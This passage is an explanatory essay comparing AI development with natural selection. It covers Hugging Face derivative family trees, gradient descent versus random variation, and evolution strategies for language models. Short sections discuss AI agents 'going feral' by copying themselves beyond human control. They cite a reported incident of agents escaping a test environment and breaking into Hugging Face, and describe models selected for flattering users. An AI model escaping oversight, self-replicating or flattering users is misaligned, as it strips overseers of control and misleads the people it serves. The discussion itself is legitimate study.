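**Vertical or horizontal inheritance.** In the paradigm case of natural selection, traits pass only from parents to offspring, and the lines of descent form a branching tree. AI developers also take ideas from rivals and from older systems that aren't ancestors of their own. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lines of descent become tangled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* gives a reason: when individuals can learn from others besides their parents, a trait can spread even though it lowers the fitness of those who have it. Suppose a small company publishes a training method, larger rivals adopt it, and the small company goes bankrupt. The method has spread although the first models to use it left no descendants, so counting their descendants would wrongly suggest that it had failed.

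**Direction by intelligent agents.** Boudry and Friederich consider this the most important dimension. People can direct evolution by choosing which variants to make or by choosing which ones reproduce, and the second matters more. A dog breeder can't control mutations but decides which dogs reproduce. Biologists usually call a species domesticated when people control its reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich say that AI is domesticated in this sense. GPT-4, for example, did not make slightly different copies of itself that competed to become GPT-5. They add that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and could select AI weapons for how well they kill.

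Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He argues that the people who seem to be in control are often only responding to competition. He sees little difference between natural selection and the choice of a company that must pick the most competitive AI or go out of business. Boudry and Friederich reply that, whatever the process is called, what matters is predicting which traits it will produce. Wolves and spaniels both meet Lewontin's conditions, but predicting the shape of a spaniel's ears requires knowing what people find cute.

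Hendrycks is right that developers can't choose freely, but the pressure on them comes from customers, investors, rivals and regulators, and a forecaster can directly study what those people want. A stronger objection to Boudry and Friederich is that breeders can only select for what they can observe, a point the two concede. Traditional plant breeders knew nothing about genes, and some of their potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that people may likewise have to choose AI systems by their behavior, without understanding how they work. So people direct the evolution of the traits they test for, while other traits may evolve unnoticed.

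### What is the evolving population?

To place AI in a Darwinian space, we have to specify which things are reproducing. "AI" in general is too broad, because according to *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis*, the members of a Darwinian population have to affect one another's fitness. Two chatbots that compete for the same customers affect each other's fitness, but a chatbot and a weather-forecasting program hardly do.

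Training a model's parameters is a poor example of natural selection. There is normally only one set of parameters, and each adjustment overwrites the previous values, so there are no rival variants to select among. Some developers breed many programs and keep the best, but people design and run the selection process.

Model versions, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, seem more promising because they look like generations. But developers often train a new version from scratch, so it may inherit data, code and know-how from its predecessor but none of its parameters. It is also unclear what counts as an offspring. A popular model may have a million running copies, but they are identical and usually leave no successors. They are like liver cells, which divide many times but contribute nothing to the next generation of animals, while the files and methods that the developer keeps are more like eggs and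 sperm. This split between body and reproductive cells is another of Godfrey-Smith's dimensions, and it is extreme in deployed AI.

Open-weight derivatives fit natural selection better. These are models made by modifying another model whose parameters, or weights, are public. Each has an identifiable parent, inherits most of that parent's parameters, and can have derivatives of its own.

Agent programs are the instructions, tools and stored notes that let a model carry out long tasks. People copy and edit them like other software, so new versions inherit features from older ones, with variations. But the same agent program can run on different models, and a single task may involve several programs, so it is hard to say what counts as one individual.

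Companies compete, but they mostly grow or shrink instead of having offspring. Boudry and Friederich treat empires as marginal cases of natural selection for the same reason. Ideas, such as a new architecture or training method, spread through all the other candidates for what evolves. They are good candidates themselves, since they persist while models and companies come and go. But they combine so freely that it is often impossible to say which idea descends from which.

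### Drexler's objection

In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2026) argues that what selection produces depends on the unit it acts on. In biology, selection acts on whole organisms. An organism that dies before reproducing passes nothing on, so all of a living animal's ancestors survived long enough to reproduce. In AI development, selection acts on parameters, architectures, training procedures and datasets. Developers keep the ones that perform well on tasks, and this selection does not reward a system for its own continued existence.

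Drexler adds that an AI system may have no lasting self to preserve. A single application can call on dozens of models, each of which runs for one job and then stops. He also describes "fleet learning", in which many copies of a system pool their experience and all receive the same updates, so the knowledge lasts even if a particular copy does not.

Boudry uses this argument against three biologists and AI scholars who had warned about "evolvable AI". A moth's deceptive wing markings may help it leave more offspring and so spread its genes. Boudry says that a deployed language model's future spread, by contrast, does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

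Whole AI systems do face selection, but for pleasing people, not for surviving without them. Suppose users give high ratings to a model that flatters them, and its developer keeps it on sale and trains the next version on those ratings. The flattery has then affected what the developer copies. Drexler's version of the argument allows for this, since he says that developers deploy systems according to how well they serve people and compares the process to breeding domestic animals.

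Hendrycks and Drexler are closer on the unit of selection than their conclusions suggest. Hendrycks writes in his textbook that the relevant level of selection for AI is information, and the parameters, architectures and procedures on Drexler's list are all information. They disagree about which traits this selection favours, in particular whether it favours systems that promote their own spread. Neither Lewontin's conditions nor the choice of unit can settle this disagreement.

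### Family trees on Hugging Face

Open-weight derivatives are the only candidate whose inheritance researchers have measured on a large scale. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Many entries name a parent model, so the researchers could draw family trees.

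One tree begins with an IBM language model and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model has eighteen children, only two of which have children of their own. Elsewhere on the site, some lines of descent reach nearly forty generations.

Laufer and colleagues used each model's metadata as a stand-in for DNA. This metadata consists of tags that record details such as the model's task, its licence and the languages it supports. They scored pairs of models by how many terms the two had in common, giving rare terms more weight. Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs, and close relatives were generally more alike than distant ones, as one would expect from inheritance.

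But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which is the opposite of what random mutation would produce. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each child changes ten of them at random. Each child then shares 90 traits with the parent, but two siblings share only about 81, because each has its own ten changes. If both children have the same ten changes, each still shares 90 traits with the parent, but the two share all 100 with each other. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations on Hugging Face are frequent and directed.

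Among individual traits, the licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 cases of inheritance, and the task changed in 23%. The changes mostly went in one direction. The researchers could arrange the twenty most common licences in an order that accounted for 84% of licence changes, and an order for tasks accounted for 95% of task changes. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. Models that supported many languages tended to have offspring that listed only English. A child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had documentation with text indicating that software had generated it.

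This is good evidence of heredity and directed variation, but weaker evidence of selection. The Price equation divides the total change in a population into the effect of selection and the average change from parent to offspring. The trends in licences, languages and tasks belong to the second part, because they show what people change when they make a derivative. Evidence of selection would be that models with a certain trait have more derivatives because of it. Laufer and colleagues attribute the trends to "environmental pressures" such as demand for English-language products. This is plausible, but such pressures can influence what people change even if no model has more derivatives than another.

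The metadata also give little information about ability. Developers choose a licence from a list, and two models with identical tags could differ greatly in skill. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from the tools used to make and upload them, which can fill in the same text automatically. The researchers acknowledge that changes to the website may have affected the data, and they suggest studying the models' parameters directly. They also left merges, which combine two or more models, out of the comparison of relatives. Merges are still fairly rare, but if they become common, the separate trees could join into one huge network.

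### Where the evolutionary model helps

*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* argues that one can always define "Darwinian" broadly enough to cover a case such as culture, so the important question is whether doing so is useful. This applies equally to AI. The table gives rough judgements of where three kinds of AI fall on Godfrey-Smith's dimensions. The last column describes a possible population, not an established one.

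| | Frontier models | Open-weight derivatives | Self-copying agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying** | Exact, but new versions are often trained afresh | Exact until someone modifies the copy | Exact unless something alters the copy |
| **Variation** | A few large, planned changes | Many planned changes, mostly small | Planned edits, errors or both |
| **Fitness landscape** | Matters little, because developers can make large jumps | Fairly smooth for light retraining | Probably rugged for changes to code |
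| **Inheritance** | Largely horizontal | Mostly vertical, with some merging | Vertical, unless agents exchange code |
| **Direction** | A few developers decide | Many developers decide separately | No person controls copying |
| **Value of the evolutionary model** | Low | Moderate | High if the copies vary |

The evolutionary model adds little to predictions about frontier models, the most capable ones from the leading developers. It predicts that the fittest systems will spread, but the only way to find out which frontier models are fittest is to ask what their developers can afford, what customers will pay for, and what the law allows. It is easier to use those answers to predict the next model directly.

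Knowing which model an open-weight derivative came from helps predict its properties. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a popular model has good reason to check its derivatives for the same flaw, because they inherited its parameters. But the simplest evolutionary model, with random mutation, incorrectly predicts how closely models with the same parent resemble each other. A better evolutionary model has to include what the people making derivatives want.

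The evolutionary model would be most useful for agents that copy themselves without human control. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. Suppose one agent in a thousand has a heritable trait, and the number of agents with the trait grows 5% per day relative to the number without it. If the advantage lasts, agents with the trait will make up about 12% of the population after 100 days and 95% after 200. This holds whatever the trait is and whether or not anybody wants it. The calculation would be useless for a domesticated system, because the owner could withdraw the successful variant at any time.

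The prediction holds only if the copies differ in ways they pass on. Otherwise they will multiply like ordinary computer viruses, without adapting. The advantage also has to last for many generations, and it may not if the agents are intelligent enough to redesign themselves. Boudry and Friederich expect such agents to plan their own evolution, which would move them away from the paradigm corner again.

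A reader commenting on Boudry's article argues that the line between domesticated and feral AI has already disappeared, citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The incident shows that agents can temporarily escape their developer's control, which is the first step towards going feral. For natural selection to take over, the escaped agents would also have to keep making copies that differ, and the differences would have to affect which copies survive.

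## How does training by gradient descent differ from selection among random variants?

Suppose a developer wants to improve a neural network with a billion parameters. One way is to make a thousand copies, randomly change every parameter in each, test the copies and keep the best. Each test produces a single score for all billion changes together, so the developer can't tell which changes helped and which did harm. Natural selection has the same limitation. A rabbit that raises ten young passes on harmful mutations along with helpful ones, and the number of young doesn't show which are which.

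Gradient descent needs only one copy. Software runs the network on some examples and measures the error. It then works backwards through the network, layer by layer, and calculates how much the error would change if each parameter were slightly higher. This backward calculation, called backpropagation, uses the chain rule from calculus. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, give the rule for the adjustment that follows:

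new value = old value − learning rate × slope of the error

Gradient descent calculates a slope for each parameter, then subtracts that slope times a learning rate chosen by the developer. If raising a parameter by 0.001 would raise the error by 0.002, the slope is 2, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the software lowers the parameter by 0.02. In a model with a billion parameters, one trial gives a billion slopes, whereas a trial in selection among random variants gives one score.

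### A thousand random steps against one gradient step

Any change to a network with a billion parameters can be treated as a step in a space with a billion dimensions. If the step is short and the error changes smoothly, the improvement is proportional to how far the step goes in the direction of the gradient. A gradient step goes entirely in that direction, while a random step of the same length is spread across a billion perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras, the squares of the random step's components add up to the square of its length, so its typical component in any one direction is its length divided by the square root of a billion, or about 1/31,600 of its length. A random step therefore typically changes the error by about 1/31,600 as much as a gradient step does.

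Half of all random steps go slightly the wrong way. The part along the gradient follows a bell curve, and the highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. So:

best of 1,000 random steps ÷ gradient step ≈ 3.2 ÷ 31,600 ≈ 1/10,000

Testing more variants improves the best step only slowly. The best of a million draws averages about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, which is only about 50% better than the best of a thousand.

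The random method also takes more computing. The backward calculation takes roughly twice as much computing as running the network forward, so a gradient takes about as much as three trials. A thousand trials use over 300 times as much computing as a gradient and achieve a ten-thousandth of the improvement, which makes the gradient about three million times as efficient.

The ratio is so large because the network has so many parameters. In a network with only 100, the best of 1,000 random steps would achieve about a third as much as the gradient step. We can learn little about living things from the example, because a mutation usually changes a few letters of DNA rather than the whole genome, and many lineages search at the same time. The example also assumes that the two steps should have the same length, which is fair only if length is what limits a step. That is doubtful for large language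 models.

### How much information can selection put into a genome?

Theorists have measured the limits of natural selection in bits. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each letter of DNA is one of four, so specifying it takes two bits, and specifying the three billion letters of a human genome would take six billion.

Robert Worden argued in 1995 that selection supplies these bits very slowly. Yudkowsky popularised the argument in a 2007 blog post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If each couple in a stable population has sixteen children, on average two of them, or one in eight, survive to breed. Choosing one out of eight takes three bits, so selection can supply at most three bits per generation. All the couples share a gene pool, so this limit applies to the whole species rather than to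 each family. Yudkowsky put the figure for mammals at roughly one bit, and Worden thought it was typically a small fraction of a bit.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in a 2003 textbook chapter on the advantages of sex. In his model, a population without sex gains at most about one bit of information per generation, while one with sex can gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the number of genes.

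The square root comes from the spread in fitness among individuals. Suppose there are a million genes, each with a good and a bad version, and fitness is the number of good ones. If every gene is good or bad at random, individuals have 500,000 good genes on average, with a standard deviation of 500, which is half the square root of a million. Letting only the fitter half breed raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 400 good genes, in one generation. Selection uses up some of the variation, but sex restores much of it by shuffling the genes into new combinations, whereas asexual lineages depend on new mutations.

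MacKay's result assumes that each good gene adds the same amount to fitness regardless of the other genes. Worden objected that no real organism is like this. For instance, two genes may be useful only together, and shuffling can separate them. But Worden's limit also has a restrictive assumption. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* reports that the limit did not seem to agree with a computer simulation, and suggests that it may depend on additional conditions.

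Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, explain what was missing. Worden's calculation, like an earlier one by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, was deterministic, meaning that it left out chance. Hledík and colleagues include it. They compare the states a population might reach under selection with those it might reach through mutation and luck alone, and count the difference between the two sets of probabilities as information. Their limit is:

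information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, and k is the number of parents chosen under selection for each birth, which is one in asexual reproduction and two in sexual reproduction. C is the cost of selection, which measures in bits how strongly differences in fitness bias a single choice of parent. If all individuals are equally fit, C is zero. The formula includes population size because it adds up the small biases in every choice of parent in a generation.

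Hledík and colleagues prove the limit for several standard population models, without assuming, as MacKay does, that the effects of genes add up. It can be N times higher than the old deterministic limits, but a population only gets close to it when selection on each gene is weak. A new mutation in one member of an asexual population of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance of eventually spreading to everyone by luck alone. To make this certain, selection would have to stop the other 9,999 from breeding. That supplies about 13 bits of information at a selection cost of 13 bits, or one bit per unit of cost. Selection that only slightly raises the mutation's chances supplies much less information, but it can supply up to 10,000 bits per unit of cost, because the outcome still depends mostly on luck. A genome can accumulate a lot of information from thousands of such slight biases.

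For humans, Hledík and colleagues assume an effective population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, which gives a limit of 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the genome in a million generations. They doubt this happened, since some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

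Gradient descent has no equally general limit, but there is a rough ceiling, because a model can't learn more from a text than the text contains. If each adjustment uses a million fragments of text, and each fragment carries three bits that the model failed to predict, the ceiling is three million bits per adjustment. The model retains far less than this, since much of the text is unpredictable detail. But the calculation shows that the advantage of gradient descent depends on rich feedback. When a developer trains a model on whether its answers pass a check, each attempt supplies at most one bit, however many parameters the software then adjusts.

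### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Some forms of learning are mathematically identical to selection. In Bayesian inference, a reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Selection changes each type's share of the population in the same way, with fitness in place of the probability of the evidence. Evolutionary theorists call this rule the replicator equation. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, and the evidence had a probability of 50% under the first and 55% under the second. The probability of the second hypothesis rises to 52.4%, as the fitter half's share of the population did in the example of Fisher's theorem. *Cells as the first data scientists* relies on this equivalence when it describes populations of replicators as performing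 Bayesian inference.

In *Information Geometry (Part 16)*, the mathematician John Baez (2017) shows a counterpart to Fisher's theorem, that the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance in its fitness. Learning here means change in the shares of the different types, measured by Fisher information. Frank (2009) considers this the natural measure for selection in *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information*. A population needs four times the variance to learn twice as fast, and it learns nothing if its members are identical.

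Ordinary gradient descent doesn't have this restriction, since a single network with no rivals can learn as long as its error has a slope.

But the competing variants may be inside the network. Before training, a developer sets the parameters to random values, and the network is usually far larger than the task requires. In 2018 the computer scientists Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the "lottery ticket hypothesis", that such a network contains small subnetworks whose starting values happen to let them learn well. They trained image-recognition networks, removed most of the connections, and reset the rest to their original random values. The remaining small networks could often learn as well as the full ones. When the same connections were given new random values instead, the small networks learned less well.

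On this view, training partly selects from variation that was there at the start, and a larger network starts with more candidate subnetworks. The result supports this only loosely, because the subnetworks don't copy themselves and gradient descent still has to train the successful one. Random initialization affects which parts of a network become useful, but the gradient determines how they change.

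Erden and Faltings draw a broader parallel between modern machine learning and the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that combined Darwin's selection with genetics. Both explain adaptation through many small changes that reduce error or increase fitness, and neither explains much about how the adapting system is organised. Erden and Faltings also point to a shared weakness. If developers train a network on one task and then only on another, the second round of training overwrites what the network learned in the first, because the new measure of error doesn't reward keeping it. Cave fish have lost their eyes partly for a similar reason, since selection in the dark no longer removes mutations that damage eyes.

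Gradient descent directs variation, but like selection it cannot plan ahead as an engineer can, which also matters for the premise of foresight. The slope describes only the immediate surroundings of the current model, so gradient descent is no better than evolution at reaching a design when the steps towards it are harmful. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, says that spare parameters help here, because a network that is stuck in most directions may still be free to move in others. Spare parameters can provide a way around an obstacle, but they do not reveal which designs lie beyond it.

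### Evolution strategies for language models

The calculation with a billion parameters suggests that nobody could train a large language model through random changes. Yet researchers have recently done so, at least for the last stage of training. They use evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1960s. The modern version repeats three steps:

1. Make several copies of the model and add random noise to every parameter of each.
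2. Test the copies and score each one relative to their average.
3. Average the noise patterns, weighting each by its score, and add a small multiple of the result to the original model. Patterns from below-average copies count in reverse.

The third step averages all the trials instead of using only the best one. With a billion parameters and 1,000 copies, it improves the network about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length, which is ten times as much as the best single copy does. That still seems far too little to be practical, and earlier researchers used 10,000 copies or more even for networks with at most a few million parameters.

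Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used thirty copies for models with up to eight billion parameters. Their main test was Countdown, a game in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model on whether its answers are right. The table shows the percentage of problems that four of their models solved, using the best of three reinforcement learning set-ups for each model.

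| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings of reinforcement learning separately for each model and used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout, so the comparison doesn't obviously favor their method. But they tested only one kind of puzzle, on fairly small models. Reinforcement learning is also easier to beat than the gradient in the calculation, because it has to estimate its gradients from random attempts at an answer, each of which is simply right or wrong. Both methods therefore learn by trial and error, though reinforcement learning varies the answers while evolution strategies vary the model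 itself.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) ruled out the idea that thirty copies are enough mainly because some are lucky improvements that the method then follows. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, and tested the original model alongside its thirty noisy copies in each round. At first, many copies were better than the original. Partway through training, almost none were, yet the original kept improving.

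This is possible because random steps in so many dimensions all have nearly the same length, so each copy moves about equally far from a good position and its score drops by about the same amount. The small remaining differences in score depend on whether a copy moved slightly with the gradient or slightly against it. Comparing the copies can therefore reveal which direction is better even when they are all worse than the original. With smaller random steps, more copies beat the original, but progress was slower because chance variation in the scores obscured the differences due to the gradient.

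Natural selection couldn't make progress this way. If the original competed with its thirty offspring, it would win every round and nothing would change. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the model a short distance towards the best copy each time, which improved it, but significantly less than the weighted average did. So despite their name, evolution strategies owe much of their success here to a step that has no counterpart in selection. The next model combines information from all the variants, including the failures, instead of descending from the fittest one.

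The blend is an extremely poor estimate of the gradient. Dailey and colleagues calculate that for each unit the model moves in the useful direction, it moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant ones. This ratio is √(7 billion / 30), which agrees with the reasoning about random steps. The earlier comparison wrongly assumed that the two steps had equal length. If the irrelevant movement does no harm, the developer can take a step 15,000 times as long as the gradient step and get the same improvement.

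Irrelevant movement makes the model worse only in directions where the error surface curves. Suppose that only 300 of the seven billion directions curve noticeably. With thirty copies, the harmful movement would then be about three times the useful movement (the square root of 300 ÷ 30), rather than 15,000 times. The figure of 300 is invented, but Dailey and colleagues did find that the improvement per round stopped growing at about thirty copies, as one would expect if the harmful part of the noise had become small by then. For this purpose, a model with billions of parameters behaves as if it had far fewer.

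Earlier evidence for this came from gradient descent itself. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) adjusted already trained language models along only a small number of directions and found that this could work as well as adjusting every parameter.

Even thirty copies may be more than necessary. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trace the need for so many largely to how researchers score the copies. The usual method rescales the scores in each round to a standard spread. With two copies, this always turns the better score into +1 and the worse into −1, so a lucky difference of one answer counts as much as a large difference in ability. When Cho and Han stopped rescaling, two copies were enough to improve capable models on a set of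 school mathematics problems and a question-classification test, though they don't claim that two would be enough everywhere.

### What is left of the advantage

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, show how much the success of random variation depends on earlier training by gradient descent. They took language models of different sizes that gradient descent had already trained to predict text, added random noise to them, and counted how often this improved performance on a task. The proportion of improvements rose steadily with model size. For large models, improvements were common enough that they could try thousands of random variants, keep the best fifty or so, and have these vote on each answer. With the same amount of computing for training, this did about as well as reinforcement learning or evolution strategies, though using the result takes fifty times as much computing as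 running one model. Some of the gain came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning.

Gan and Isola describe good solutions around an untrained network as needles in a haystack. They reproduced the difference between untrained and trained networks in a small network that predicts the next point on a curve. Without prior training, random changes to the network's weights hardly affected the shape of its predictions. After training on many kinds of curve, random changes produced many plausible continuations, and some fitted a new curve well. After training only on straight lines, the network already predicted straight lines almost perfectly, so random changes didn't improve its predictions. Random search works near a trained model because training has already put useful alternatives close by.

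Evolution strategies can also train a language model from scratch, but *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds that this requires large populations and that methods with only one or two trials per adjustment are unsuitable. The gradient's advantage is therefore greatest when a model is acquiring most of its general ability. It shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when a developer uses simple right-or-wrong feedback to adapt a capable model to a particular task.

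Gradient descent also requires a measure of error whose slope software can calculate, and some goals have no convenient measure of this kind. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), for example, aims to make a model accurately report whether it knows an answer.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* scores a model on the relation between two separate outputs, its answer and its statement about that answer. Such a score is awkward for standard training on individual examples, so the paper uses evolution strategies, which need only a score for the whole model.

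Many of the decisions that produce better AI have no gradient to follow. A developer can't calculate how the error would change if a research idea were slightly different, or if an agent program had 1% more of some tool. Developers choose an architecture, a dataset or a training method by thinking of candidates and testing them, and each test may require a whole training run. Gradient descent explains why a given design can learn so much from its data, but it doesn't provide a similar shortcut for finding the next design. The Singularity hypothesis depends on how quickly AI systems can find new designs.

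## How much faster is adaptation by learning and search than by selection?

Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to calculate how many generations a population needs to adapt to a sudden and permanent change in its environment. They compare a population that relies on selection alone, one whose members also pass on what they learn, and one whose members also generate and test variants of themselves. They call the last case agent-directed evolution and see the model as a quantitative form of Farmer and Belin's forecast.

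### Growth regret

Lo and Zhao's population is abstract, but birds can illustrate it. Suppose each bird nests on either high or low ground. Floods destroy every low nest in a wet year, and every high nest fails in a dry year. Each successful nest produces the same number of young. Each year is wet with probability p, and each bird inherits a probability f of nesting on high ground.

A lineage that always nested high would do best in wet years but die out in the first dry one, while a lineage with some birds nesting high and others low would survive both. Growth multiplies from year to year, so long-run success depends on the average logarithm of growth. This is highest when the fraction of birds nesting high, f, equals the probability of a wet year, p. If 60% of years are wet, the most successful lineage has 60% of its birds nesting high.

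Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by departing from this optimum:

regret = p × log(p ÷ f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − f))

The logarithms are natural. The formula is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is used in information theory to measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares how often the environment rewards each action with how often the lineage takes it. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) reaches a similar result, in which a type grows more slowly the less accurately its behaviour matches the probabilities of its environment.

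In Lo and Zhao's numerical example, p rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A lineage still at 0.4 has a regret of 0.6 × log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) + 0.4 × log(0.4 ÷ 0.6), which is 0.081, so it grows about 7.8% less per generation than an adapted lineage.

Near the optimum, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between f and p, so halving the gap cuts regret to about a quarter. A mixed population's regret depends only on its average behaviour. To cut its regret to 1% of the starting value, a population has to close about nine-tenths of the gap.

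### The three mechanisms

At the moment of change, a small share of the population already behaves in the newly optimal way. Everyone else follows the old optimum. The mechanisms differ in what happens to this unadapted majority:

- **Darwinian evolution:** its behaviour never changes. The population adapts only because the adapted lineage grows faster and gradually replaces it.
- **Lamarckian evolution:** it learns, closing a fixed fraction λ of its remaining gap in each generation, and its offspring start from there.
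- **Agent-directed evolution:** it first generates n variants of its behaviour. Each closes a random fraction of the remaining gap, anywhere from zero up to a maximum ρ, the variant's reach. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

Selection operates in all three cases. Lo and Zhao prove that regret eventually shrinks exponentially in each and derive the rates. The example uses a learning rate λ of 0.10 and one variant per generation with a reach of 0.5.

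| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Rate in the example | Fall in regret per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.162 | 15% |
| Lamarckian | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 19% |
| Agent-directed | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.824 | 56% |

Δ is the adapted lineage's growth advantage, 0.081 in the example. G is the average amount by which search reduces the logarithm of the gap. Each factor of two arises because regret depends on the square of the gap.

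Δ is missing from the two lower rows because learning makes the lineages behave more alike. As they converge, the adapted lineage loses its advantage and selection between them weakens.

### 145 generations, 22 or 6

Lo and Zhao started with one adapted individual in 10,000 and simulated 200,000 histories. The table shows the average number of generations before regret fell to a given fraction of its initial value.

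| Mechanism | Regret down to 10% | Down to 1% | Down to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, 2 variants | 2.7 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Agent-directed, 5 variants | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The Darwinian figure of 145 is easy to reproduce by hand. In a wet year, 60% of the adapted birds succeed, compared with 40% of the others, so the ratio of adapted to unadapted birds rises by a factor of 1.5. In a dry year it falls by the same factor. With six wet years in ten, the ratio grows by a net factor of 1.5 every five years on average. The adapted birds need 29 of these net increases to go from one in 10,000 to about 90% of the population, which takes 29 × 5 = 145 years.

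Most of this time is spent waiting for a rare lineage to become common. Every tenfold reduction in its initial share adds about 28 generations, a delay Lo and Zhao call the "seed penalty". If no bird has the right behaviour at the start, selection alone cannot produce it. A population that learns doesn't have to wait, because the majority improves instead of being replaced. With λ at 0.10, 9.8% of the original gap is left after 22 generations (0.9²²), however rare the adapted birds were at the start.

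The ratio of 145 to 22 overstates how much faster learning is once good variants are common. Selection takes 20 generations to reduce regret from 10% to 1% of its initial value, and learning takes 11. In the long run, the Lamarckian rate is only 1.3 times the Darwinian one. None of the settings comes from measurements of AI systems, so the example shows how the mechanisms work rather than how much faster AI will adapt than life.

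### What more variants can add

Generating more variants always speeds up adaptation in this model, but the gains diminish. How quickly they do so depends on the reach. If the reach is 1, a single variant can close almost the whole gap, and the search term G is:

G = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This sum grows without limit, but very slowly. Ten variants contribute 2.9 times as much as one, and 10,000 contribute 9.8 times as much. Lo and Zhao give OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem as an example of putting speed before cost. If each agent counted as one variant, the first ten would have provided about 30% of the benefit.

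A reach below 1 limits G. In the example, no variant can close more than half of the gap, so G can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, and one variant already provides 0.31. Even infinitely many variants would not quite double the overall rate, and the population would still need three generations to cut regret to 1%, compared with an average of 3.7 generations with twenty variants.

An agent should stop well before this if searching has a cost. Lo and Zhao calculate the number of variants that minimizes total cost when each variant costs 5% as much as a generation of learning. With a learning rate of 0.10, the best number is nine for a reach of 1, five for 0.5 and three for 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.6, these numbers fall to seven, two and one. At a reach of 0.005 and the lower learning rate, the agent does best not to search. It can therefore be rational to search less on a harder problem, because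 each attempt achieves so little.

Researchers who use language models to evolve programs face a similar choice between starting more runs and running each one longer. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compares three search strategies and finds that the best balance depends on the strategy, the task and the budget. On one task, the strategy that ranked last with a single run ranked first with forty. Many researchers use too many iterations per run and would get better results by spending the same budget on more runs.

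### When slow learning is worse than none

The ranking of the three mechanisms holds only if learning is fast enough. Lo and Zhao's condition is that λ, the fraction by which learning shrinks its gap, must exceed 1 − e^(−Δ), the fraction by which selection shrinks the unadapted lineage relative to its rival in each generation. In the example, λ must exceed 0.078.

With a learning rate of 0.05, the long-run Lamarckian rate falls to 0.103, below the Darwinian 0.162. Adding learning to selection can slow adaptation because even slow learning eventually removes the difference in growth that selection needs. The population can then adapt only as fast as it learns.

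In simulations where offspring don't inherit what their parents learned, learning can weaken selection on genes. *The Effect of Social Learning on Individual Learning and Evolution* (2014) describes this effect as "shielding", in which learning evens out the differences in fitness between agents. *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution* (2014) finds that strong learning can prevent a population from ever reaching the best genotype. When the model's organisms learned less, selection could again favor better genes over worse ones.

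But a population with a lower long-run rate can still reach a given target sooner. At a learning rate of 0.05, Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian population cuts regret to 1% of its initial value in about 46 generations, compared with 145 for the Darwinian one, because it has no seed penalty. By the formulas, selection would overtake it only after roughly 310 generations, when regret would be about a hundred-trillionth of its initial value. Selection alone reaches the 1% target sooner only if the learning rate is below about 0.016. At 0.01, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations.

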